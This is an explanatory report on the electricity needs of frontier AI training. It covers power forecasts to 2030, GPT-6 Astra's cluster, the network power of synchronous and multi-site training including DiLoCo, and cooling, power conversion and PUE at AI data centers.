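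The ceiling means that more reinforcement learning on the same model eventually stops helping, but a larger model can get further. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models reached higher scores. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones did better for the same compute. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes a large pretraining run more valuable instead of replacing it. But the evidence comes mostly from mathematics problems and from runs thousands of times smaller than the largest ones.

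### The 2025 forecast and what has happened since

All of these trends affect how much power a single run needs. In an August 2025 study, EPRI estimated that facility power for the largest runs had grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and Grok 3 on one with a capacity of about 150 MW. The largest runs needed 100 to 150 MW when the study appeared, and EPRI forecast 1 to 2 GW for 2028 and, as mentioned earlier, 4 to 16 GW for 2030.

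The forecast divides the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency (FLOP per second per watt), because both reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute.

| Growth per year | Past trend | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Run length | 1.26× | 1.10× to 1.20× |
| Energy efficiency | 1.4× | 1.33× to 1.52× |
| Power | 2.27× | 2.2× to 2.9× |

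For the past trend, 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) gives 2.27, close to the 2.2 that the study measured directly. The match is partly luck, because the run-length growth of 1.26 in the table comes from a broad set of notable models. Frontier runs grew longer by about 50 percent a year, and using 1.5 instead would lower the result to 1.9.

Power is projected to grow faster than before, mainly because the length of training runs is expected to level off. The higher efficiency figure is based on developers switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers within five years, which would double efficiency on top of the usual improvements in chips. The trend line stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, so five years of growth would bring it to about 4 GW in 2030 at 2.2-fold a year, or about 16 GW at 2.9-fold.

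The study cautions that the three factors affect one another. If developers can't lengthen their runs, they might build larger clusters, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less compute. The study also didn't examine in detail whether utilities could supply that much power, and it called the upper end of the range less likely.

GPT-6 Astra is a first test of the forecast. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB200. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* at one point describes them as more than 100,000 server racks, which would be over 7 million GPUs needing about 15 GW of IT power.

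Epoch AI's figure of 288 MW for Stargate Abilene in March 2026 is within the 251 to 293 MW that 100,000 GB200s need. The forecast's trend line implies 260 to 400 MW for the largest run in mid-2026, so Astra is near the bottom of that range. But power has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since Grok 3, which used 150 MW.

Training compute may also have grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold growth a year. If Astra's run used 100,000 GB200s for 100 days at 35 percent utilization, it took about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.5 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit ones. If compute had kept to the trend since Grok 3, it would have reached almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Even with 8-bit numbers, the same GPUs would have needed most of a year to reach that total.

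These comparisons could understate the growth. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, and other developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, mentioned the 100,000 GPUs only in connection with pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have used additional chips. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported his remark in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026).

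Power could soon rise much faster. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang said 400,000 more GPUs were on the way. If they are GB200s, they will need 1.0 to 1.2 GW of facility power. A single run using all of them would reach the forecast's level for 2028, but OpenAI could also divide them among several jobs.

In the longer term, the supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. Developers have outpaced the supply by training for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

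## Why are training chips wired together at one site, and what does the network cost in power?

A training run on 100,000 GPUs produces a single set of weights, so the GPUs have to combine their results every few seconds. The network they use for this takes about a fifth of a site's IT power. Developers usually keep a run at one site because short links are fast and use little energy, but Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and researchers have trained much smaller models over ordinary long-distance connections.

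### One step of synchronous training

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. In its simplest form, a step has four parts:

1. Software takes a batch of text and gives each group of chips a different share of it.
2. Each group runs its text through its own copy of the model and calculates a gradient, the list of how a small change to each weight would affect the error.
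3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same changes to its weights, so the copies stay identical.

The averaged gradient is the same as one enormous computer would have calculated from the whole batch. Batches are large. DeepSeek used up to 63 million tokens at a time for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

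Groups often combine their gradients by passing the numbers around a ring, because sending every gradient to one central computer would overload it. With four groups, the software cuts each gradient into four pieces. Each group sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Once a sum is complete, it travels around the ring until every group has a copy. The pieces move at the same time and in both directions, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way, however many groups there are.

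No group can finish a step until it has the numbers from all the others, so the slowest chip determines how long the step takes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs that Meta built with 150 MW of power. If a lower power limit slows one GPU, the others wait for it and their power draw falls as well. Meta's software therefore avoids making large power cuts to a few GPUs. To save 10 kW, taking 10 W from each of 1,000 GPUs is better than taking 100 W from each of 100.

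A broken chip can stop the whole training run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) assumes this failure rate in its simulations, and the rate seems realistic. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour, in a run that Epoch AI guesses used 18,000 to 180,000 chips. At one failure per chip per year, a cluster of that size would have 2 to 20 interruptions an hour.

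Developers reduce the time lost to failures by keeping spare copies of the model. For its first Gemini models, Google kept these copies in memory so that a run could resume quickly from an intact copy. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the share of time the largest run spent on useful work rose from 85 to 97 percent.

### Splitting the data and the model

The four-part step above is data parallelism, in which each group has the whole model and a different share of the data. The groups need to exchange only one gradient per step, and they can start sending parts of it before they finish calculating the rest.

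A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within a group also have to split the model between them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and a GB200 GPU has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory. Storing the weights alone would take eleven GPUs, and training has to store gradients and intermediate results too.

Models consist of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of every layer. Each does part of a large multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before they can continue. They do this several times per layer, so they need links with very high bandwidth (data carried per second) and very short delays.

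In pipeline parallelism, different chips run different layers of the model and exchange results only at the boundaries between their layers. While one chip works on the first part of a batch, the chip before it can start on the second part, so delays matter less. Many recent models also use mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The chips have to send each token to wherever its sub-networks are, and this traffic comes in irregular bursts.

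Developers combine these methods according to the speed of the links. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small models, describes training on Google's own chips, which came in pods of 256 with fast internal links. For a model with 7 billion weights, Google divided each copy over 16 chips, put 16 copies in a pod and used 16 pods, which makes 256 copies on 4,096 chips. Traffic between the chips sharing a copy stayed inside the pod, and only the gradients crossed the slower data center network between pods.

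### How long an exchange takes

The time for an exchange has two parts:

time = signal delay + amount of data ÷ bandwidth.

The delay grows with distance because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of glass fiber, and no equipment can make it faster. Bandwidth depends on how many cables and transceivers the owner is willing to pay for.

The table compares the bandwidth available to each GPU over three distances. Within the rack, each GB200 GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Across the building, it has 100 GB/s in Meta's network, twice the bandwidth in Nvidia's reference design. Between cities, it has about 4.7 GB/s, its share of a very large hypothetical fiber link that Epoch AI designed.

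| | Inside a rack | Across a building | Between cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 m | 500 m | 1,000 km |
| Round trip in the cable | 0.02 microseconds | 5 microseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Time for one GPU to send 1 gigabyte | 1.1 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | about 220 milliseconds |
| 400 round trips, one after another | 0.008 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds | 4 seconds |

If a step takes 5 seconds and each GPU has to send about 1 gigabyte of gradients, data parallelism works at all three distances, because even between cities the exchange takes only 4 or 5 percent of the step.

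Suppose the model has 100 layers and the chips use tensor parallelism with four exchanges per layer, or 400 per step. Between cities, the signal delay alone would add 4 seconds to the 5-second step, and more bandwidth wouldn't reduce it. Across a building, the delay would be tolerable, but the chips would have only a ninth of the bandwidth they have inside the rack. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a rack or pod where they can.

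Pipeline parallelism falls between the two. With four stations, each part of a batch makes six one-way trips, three forward through the layers and three back. If the stations were in different cities, these trips would take about 30 milliseconds in total, and the stations could work on other parts in the meantime.

### Why serving needs fewer links

Serving a trained model produces no gradients, and each copy can answer its own users without sending anything it computes to the other copies. A trillion weights at one byte each fit in the memory of six GB200 GPUs. Operators use more GPUs than that to leave room for users' conversations and to answer faster, but a copy rarely needs more than one rack.

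The links inside the rack still matter for serving, because the chips that share a copy of the model use tensor parallelism for every token. Nvidia advertises its NVL72 rack as a single giant GPU for serving models with a trillion weights. Serving mostly doesn't need the network that joins thousands of racks, so an operator can put copies at many sites, and if one site fails the others continue.

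The sites don't have to be near users. Epoch AI calculates that spreading copies of a model across the eastern United States would save at most 25 milliseconds per answer, while users of current models typically wait seconds for the first word.

### The power of switches and transceivers

A training network has two main parts, one inside the racks and one between them. In an NVL72 rack, nine trays of switches connect every GPU directly to every other. The market research firm LightCounting counts 5,184 copper cables in the rack. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) models each tray as drawing 1.7 kW, so the nine trays would take 15.3 kW of the rack's 120 kW, or about 212 W per GPU.

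Data travels between racks through three layers of switches. The first layer connects the racks, the second connects the first-layer switches, and the third connects the second-layer switches. For every 72 GPUs, Meta's cluster has on average 3 switches in the first layer, 0.5 in the second and 2.25 in the third. Each switch uses about 1.9 kW, for a total of 11.1 kW, or 154 W per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that the switches use 8 to 9 percent of the site's 150 MW.

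Links between racks are usually optical, with a transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back. *Opus* (2026), a paper on optical networks for AI clusters, reports that a transceiver uses 10 W at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and 16 W at 800 Gb/s. In a full three-layer network, each GPU accounts for three links and therefore six transceivers, which together would use 96 W at 800 Gb/s.

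| Equipment | Power per GPU | Share of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Switches inside a standard NVL72 rack | 212 W | 10% |
| Switches inside Meta's racks | 261 W | 14% |
| Switches between Meta's racks | 154 W | 8 to 9% |
| Transceivers in a full three-layer network | 96 W | 5% |

The rows overlap because a switch also powers the transceivers plugged into it. Meta spread each group of 72 GPUs over two racks to make room for the extra network cards that provide 100 GB/s per GPU. Each rack has a full set of switches, so Meta's internal switches use more power than the standard ones. Meta also limited its GPUs to 960 W instead of 1,200 W, which makes everything else a larger share of the total.

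Together, the switches inside and between racks use about 18 percent of IT power for a standard rack with a network like Meta's, and 23 percent for Meta's own design. Both figures leave out the servers' network cards, whose power Meta keeps confidential. In the formula for facility power, the switches inside racks are part of server power, and those between racks are part of the 14 percent IT overhead.

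Shainer (2025), who runs Nvidia's networking business, gave a figure that looks higher. *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* puts the power of the optical network at 10 percent of "compute resources" and estimates 40 MW of transceivers for 100,000 AI servers, compared with 2.3 MW in a traditional cloud data center. If each server has four GPUs, as in an NVL72 rack, 40 MW is 100 W per GPU, close to the 96 W above. That is roughly 10 percent of the GPU's own power, but only about 5 percent of all IT power.

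Fewer layers would save power. A large switch can handle 51,200 Gb/s, or 64 links of 800 Gb/s. Each first-layer switch uses half its links for GPUs and half for the next layer, so two layers can connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. Three layers can connect 65,536, and a larger cluster needs a fourth.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) introduced MRC, a method OpenAI developed with Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, MRC can split each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s connections, each on its own parallel network. Each switch can then have 512 links instead of 64, so two layers of switches can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Data passes through fewer switches, and The Decoder reports that this lowers power use and cost.

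### Copper and built-in optics

A plain copper cable uses no power of its own. But electrical signals weaken quickly with distance at these speeds, so plain copper works only over a few meters. That is one reason manufacturers pack so many GPUs into one rack.

Optical links inside the rack would use a lot of power. An NVL72 GPU sends 7,200 Gb/s, which would take nine 800 Gb/s transceivers at its end and nine at the switch. At 16 W each, they would use 288 W per GPU, or about 21 kW per rack. The equipment vendor FiberMall similarly estimates that copper saves up to 20 kW per rack, a sixth of the rack's power.

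Beyond the rack, Nvidia has reduced the power that optical links use by moving the optics into the switch. In an ordinary switch, the signal has to cross a circuit board to reach a transceiver at the front. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at 22 decibels, which leaves less than 1 percent of the signal's power, so a processor in the transceiver has to restore the signal. Placing the optics next to the switch chip reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40 percent of the power and makes the processor unnecessary. Nvidia says this cuts the power the optics use from 25 W to 5 W per port.

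The saving for a whole switch is smaller, because the switch chip still draws power. The cloud company Lambda installed some of the first switches with built-in optics in 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* lists 7.0 kW for a conventional switch and 3.95 kW for the new one, a saving of 44 percent. Each has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, so the saving is about 21 W per port. A full three-layer network has five switch ports per GPU, so built-in optics would save about 106 W per GPU. At a site with 100,000 GB200s, that comes to about 11 MW, or 5 percent of IT power.

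Microsoft has tried to shorten the cables instead. Its Fairwater data centers, built for AI, have two stories so that racks can be closer together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives shorter delays, better reliability and lower cost as the reasons.

### Training across several sites

Google has the clearest record of training frontier models in more than one data center. It trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on groups of chips in several data centers, connected by a network fast enough for synchronous training. As with Gemma, Google divided the model among the chips in each group and the data among the groups. For Gemini 2.5, it connected several pods of 8,960 chips in the same way.

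It is less clear how far apart these data centers were. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google didn't reveal how many sites it used for the first Gemini model or how far apart they were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5's chips were in two to four nearby buildings and estimates their total power at 20 to 200 MW. EPRI wrote in 2025 that developers had demonstrated synchronization over 15 to 50 miles. At 50 miles, a signal's round trip takes less than a millisecond, so these runs are weak evidence about training across sites in different states.

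In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fiber network. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to the technology news site GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, described "a network of sites supporting that one job." The announcements don't name any model that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained across both sites. They also describe using the network to move different kinds of work between sites, which is much easier than training one model synchronously across them.

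The link would still be valuable if it works as Microsoft describes. Epoch AI recorded 450,000 H100-equivalents in Wisconsin in spring 2026 and expected 740,000 in Atlanta by June. Together, the two sites would have about 1.2 million, slightly more than Colossus 2.

Over 10 km, Nvidia's new network equipment exchanged gradients 1.9 times as fast as standard equipment, according to Shainer. In 2025, the company also trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

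### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

In 2025, Epoch AI studied whether a much larger training run could be split across distant sites. Its design has 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with about 300 to 800 MW to spare, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together, the sites draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GB200 GPUs. In about 100 days, they could do 100 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run used.

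The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, so each gradient is about 144 terabytes. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and sending the data takes another 190 milliseconds on links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of a step. Even if the GPUs sat idle during each exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

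Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion for the buildings. The GPU racks would cost about another $150 billion.

The conclusion depends heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments on smaller runs, and that size is 17 times that of DeepSeek's largest batches. With batches of 63 million tokens, the same cluster would take only about 0.27 seconds per step, and a 220-millisecond exchange could lengthen the run by 80 percent. Doing some of the exchange during the computation or adding fiber would reduce the delay, but the signal would still take 24 milliseconds to arrive.

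### Exchanging less often

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites by not requiring their copies of the model to match after every step. Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared set of weights, from which they all continue training. If the sites exchange weights every 24 steps, they send about a twenty-fourth as much data as they would by exchanging them after every step.

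The original DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites but still sends it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Both versions wait for the slowest site. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in 2026, doesn't have to, because each site sends its pieces to a central program that averages whatever has arrived. A site that has fallen behind or broken down can rejoin later.

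*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran more than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training over the same kind of links. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s. The resulting models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with conventional training.

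The method also handles chip failures better. In simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, clusters using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training with software that lets the remaining chips continue after a failure. Google could also combine two generations of chips in one run without slowing the faster ones.

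These results come from small models. The main failure experiments used a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. After further training, the DiLoCo version scored lower than the conventional model on a test of knowledge (18.6 percent against 21.4 percent) but higher on mathematics. Google's researchers found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but the largest models they compared had 9 billion weights.

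Some companies go further and train over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. By sending less data, the startups Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis have trained models with billions of weights.

### Why companies still prefer one site

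Spreading training across several sites can make it easier to find power. Utilities hesitate to commit billions of dollars to a single customer that might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites can also use spare capacity wherever it exists. Reinforcement learning is especially well suited to multiple sites because the chips that generate practice answers need to exchange little data.

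But each extra site needs its own permits, construction workers and suppliers, and each long link is another thing that can fail. Using several sites also complicates saving a run's progress and scheduling its work. Developers with a single site can adopt training methods that need more communication, which a group of distant sites might not be able to run. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can find power for and to link several only when they have no better option.

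Developers have mostly concentrated computing at single sites so far. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, and the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The data center developer Crusoe has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW, as much power as Epoch AI's 23 hypothetical sites combined.

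## How much power do cooling and power conversion add?

Cooling and power conversion typically add 20 to 50 percent to the power capacity a large AI site needs for its computers. Epoch AI puts the IT power capacity of the 99 AI data centers it tracks at 15.7 GW and their facility capacity at 20.4 GW, so everything except the computers accounts for 4.7 GW. Most of that is for cooling, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. A rack that draws 120 kW gives off as much heat as 80 portable heaters of 1,500 W each.

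### How heat leaves the building

Heat first has to get from the chips into the building's cooling system. In an air-cooled data center, fans inside each server blow air over metal fins attached to the chips, and larger units then cool the warm air. In a liquid-cooled data center, pumps push liquid through a metal plate on top of each chip, and the liquid passes its heat to the building's water pipes.

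The building then has to release the heat outdoors. A chiller does this with a compressor, like a refrigerator, so it can cool water well below the outdoor temperature. A dry cooler works like a car's radiator and has only fans and pumps, so it can't make the water colder than the air outside. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which carries heat away. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares the main combinations. It uses "economizer" to mean equipment that lets the chiller stay off when the weather is cool enough.

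| System | How it removes heat | Electricity | Water used on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Compressor, with fans that blow outdoor air over hot coils | High | Almost none |
| Water-cooled chiller | Compressor and cooling tower | Medium | Highest |
| Waterside economizer | Cooling tower alone when possible, chiller at other times | Low | High |
| Airside economizer | Outdoor air through the building, chiller on hot days | Low | Little |
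| Dry cooler | Fans and pumps, chiller on hot days | Low | None, unless it sprays water in hot weather |

An air-cooled chiller can serve liquid-cooled racks, since its name describes only how it releases heat outdoors.

Evaporating water for cooling saves electricity. If evaporation carried away all the heat from the computers, it would take about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American data centers averaged only 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2023, because many use no evaporation or use it for only part of the year. At that rate, 100 MW of computers running all day would use about 860,000 liters. The researchers expect the average to rise to between 0.45 and 0.48 liters by 2028, partly because many liquid-cooled AI sites use cooling towers.

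### Why dense racks need liquid, and why it can be warm

A rack in an ordinary data center commonly holds about 10 kW of equipment, while an NVL72 rack draws more than 100 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 76 percent of operators had no rack of 30 kW or more.

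Air can't easily carry that much heat out of a rack. If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through, a 10 kW rack needs about half a cubic meter of air per second and a 120 kW rack needs 6.6 cubic meters. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so pushing twice as much air through the same openings takes about eight times the power. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so less than two liters of water per second would cool the 120 kW rack with the same 15 °C rise.

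Because liquid removes heat so well, it can cool a chip even when the liquid itself is warm. That saves electricity at the chiller, where the power depends on how far the compressor has to raise the temperature of the heat. For an ideal chiller,

compressor power = heat removed × (T_out − T_in) ÷ T_in,

where T_in is the temperature of the cooled water and T_out the temperature at which the chiller releases the heat, both in kelvins. Suppose it is 35 °C outside and the chiller releases heat at 50 °C. To remove 100 MW of heat, it needs at least 12 MW if it cools the water to 15 °C, but only 6.6 MW if it cools the water to 30 °C. Real chillers use roughly twice as much.

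If 45 °C water can cool the chips, the outdoor air is cooler than the water, so a dry cooler can remove the heat without a compressor. Shehabi and colleagues assumed such equipment for liquid-cooled AI sites, but their model still includes a chiller for hours when the weather is too hot.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity may arrive at a large site at 35,000 volts, while the chips run at about one volt. On the way, it passes through several converters, each of which turns some of it into heat. A transformer first lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 volts. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries to cover power cuts, then typically converts the alternating current (AC) from the grid into direct current (DC) and back again. Power supplies in the rack convert it to DC at about 50 volts, and regulators next to the chip lower that to about one volt.

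In *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026), Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues calculated the losses inside the rack from manufacturers' efficiency curves. The table combines their full-load figures with illustrative values for the transformer and UPS. The 95 percent UPS efficiency is near the middle of the 90 to 99 percent range that Shehabi and colleagues assumed for AI sites.

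| Step | Efficiency | Lost from each 100 W | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99% | 1.0 W | Facility overhead |
| UPS | 95% | 5.0 W | Facility overhead |
| Rack power supply, AC to 400 V DC | 98.5% | 1.4 W | IT power |
| Rack power supply, 400 V to 51 V | 98% | 1.9 W | IT power |
| Regulators next to the chip | 93.6% | 5.8 W | IT power |

About 85 W of every 100 W reach the chip, or between 80 W and 89 W depending on the UPS's efficiency. The last conversion step is the least efficient in the rack, partly because the current is very high. Supplying 5,000 W at one volt takes 5,000 amperes. The cooling system also has to remove the heat from the losses inside the building.

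Converters waste a larger share of the power when lightly loaded, and the load in AI training rises and falls as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Joshi and colleagues modeled a load that switched between 5,000 W and 510 W every half second. Power conversion inside the rack was 89.45 percent efficient, compared with 90.96 percent for a steady load with the same average. At a site whose racks draw a gigawatt, the difference would be about 17 MW. The real loss is probably smaller, because the modeled load fell to a tenth of its maximum, while Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* puts the low point of a rack's swings at around 30 percent.

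### What higher-voltage direct current would save

Nvidia and other companies want to distribute electricity inside data centers at 800 volts of direct current, mainly to reduce the current that dense racks need. Current is power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack supplied at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data center power systems, attributes the change to this high current rather than to efficiency alone.

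The heat that a wire gives off is proportional to the square of the current:

loss = current² × resistance.

*Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that a 600 kW rack needs 12,500 amperes at 48 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. The same copper would lose 278 times less power at 800 volts, but designers would use most of that advantage to make the copper thinner. SemiAnalysis also estimates that power supplies for such a rack at about 50 volts would fill the entire rack, leaving no room for computers.

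*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the change in three stages. Operators would first put power supplies in a separate rack, which converts the building's alternating current to 800 volts DC for the computing racks beside it. They would then convert all the power once, at a central point, and connect batteries directly to the DC supply in place of a conventional UPS. Finally, electronic converters called solid-state transformers would replace the ordinary transformer and turn medium-voltage grid power directly into DC.

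Nvidia expects up to 5 percent better end-to-end efficiency, which would save as much as 50 MW at a one-gigawatt facility. This is a vendor's upper limit, and the saving depends on what the new system replaces. Removing a UPS that is 90 percent efficient saves far more than removing one that is 99 percent efficient. Converting 800 volts to about 12 volts in one step next to the chip could also save a little power. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a reported improvement of about 1 percent compared with converting in several steps.

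Direct current is also harder to switch off safely. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps a circuit breaker interrupt it, but direct current doesn't, so an electric arc can persist. Lee and colleagues consider protection and the lack of common standards the biggest obstacles to using direct current. Alternating current remains the usual choice.

### What operators measure

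PUE varies widely among data centers. In the 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found an average annual PUE of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. Most of the improvement came before 2014, when operators made easy changes such as separating hot and cold air. New sites routinely achieve 1.3 or lower, but old ones stay in service because demand is high.

The survey average counts a small data center as much as a huge one. When the Uptime Institute weighted sites by capacity in *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average fell to 1.36. Google's average is much lower, at 1.09. In the year to early 2026, its established campuses ranged from 1.04 in Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 in Storey County, Nevada.

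In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024, a widely used figure, compared with 1.45 for all American data centers. The AI estimate is probably somewhat too low, because the model assumes that cooling systems work as designed. Shehabi and colleagues, who developed the method, point out that this is rarely true. In some data centers, one cooling unit adds moisture to the air while another removes it.

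### What PUE leaves out

PUE can rise even when a data center becomes more efficient, because fans inside servers count as IT power. A hypothetical air-cooled site with 100 MW of IT power, including 10 MW for server fans, and 20 MW of overhead has a PUE of 120 ÷ 100, or 1.20. Suppose liquid cooling cuts fan power by 8 MW and overhead by 1 MW. The site now uses 111 MW, 7.5 percent less, but its PUE rises slightly to 111 ÷ 92, or 1.21.

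Moving a power supply has a similar effect. If the site in this example moved a converter that loses 1.5 MW from its racks to a central room, its PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.22, though its electricity use would not change. The shift to 800 volts could therefore raise PUE at some sites even if it saved energy.

Warmer air in the computer rooms reduces the chillers' work but can make server fans run faster, and the extra fan power lowers PUE because it counts as IT power. Evaporating water also tends to lower PUE, which doesn't account for water use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study that Amazon's cloud business funded, found that only 13 of the 20 largest operators published both PUE and water use. Amazon and Meta reported the least water per kilowatt-hour.

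These limits matter most when people compare different kinds of sites. At a single site whose computers stay the same, PUE is still useful for tracking whether the building is becoming more or less energy efficient.

### Peak power and the annual bill

A site's power supply has to cover its hottest, busiest hour, and PUE can vary a lot with the weather. At Google's campus in Storey County, PUE averaged 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025, 1.22 in the third, and 1.14 over the full year. It was probably higher than 1.22 in the hottest hour, because a quarterly average includes cool nights.

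Epoch AI assumes by default that peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. These values are judgments based partly on annual figures, such as an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, with some allowance for hot days. Epoch AI expects higher values at sites that use air instead of evaporation to release heat.

Colossus 2 shows how much the choice matters. With 946 MW of IT power, Epoch AI's estimate before its latest update, the site would need this much power at its peak:

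- At a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need 1,135 MW.
- At a peak PUE of 1.4, it would need 1,324 MW.

The 189 MW difference is more than all the computers in the first phase of Colossus 1 needed. Where power is scarce, a higher PUE also limits how many chips a company can install. With a supply of 1,135 MW, a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 could run only 811 MW of computers, which means about 61,000 fewer GB300 GPUs than at a site with a peak PUE of 1.2.

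The energy bill depends on average power use over the year. If the computers drew 70 percent of their capacity on average and the annual PUE were 1.145, the site would use about 6.6 terawatt-hours (million megawatt-hours) a year. Using the peak PUE of 1.4 instead would give 8.1 terawatt-hours, which is 22 percent too high. Sizing the power supply with the annual PUE would be a worse mistake. It would provide 1,083 MW, and if the peak PUE were 1.4, the site would be 241 MW short on the hottest day and would have to slow down its computers.

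### Reading the coolers at Colossus 2

Because all the heat has to leave the building, Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from the coolers in satellite images. It calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead is a factor slightly above one, because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies outside the racks.

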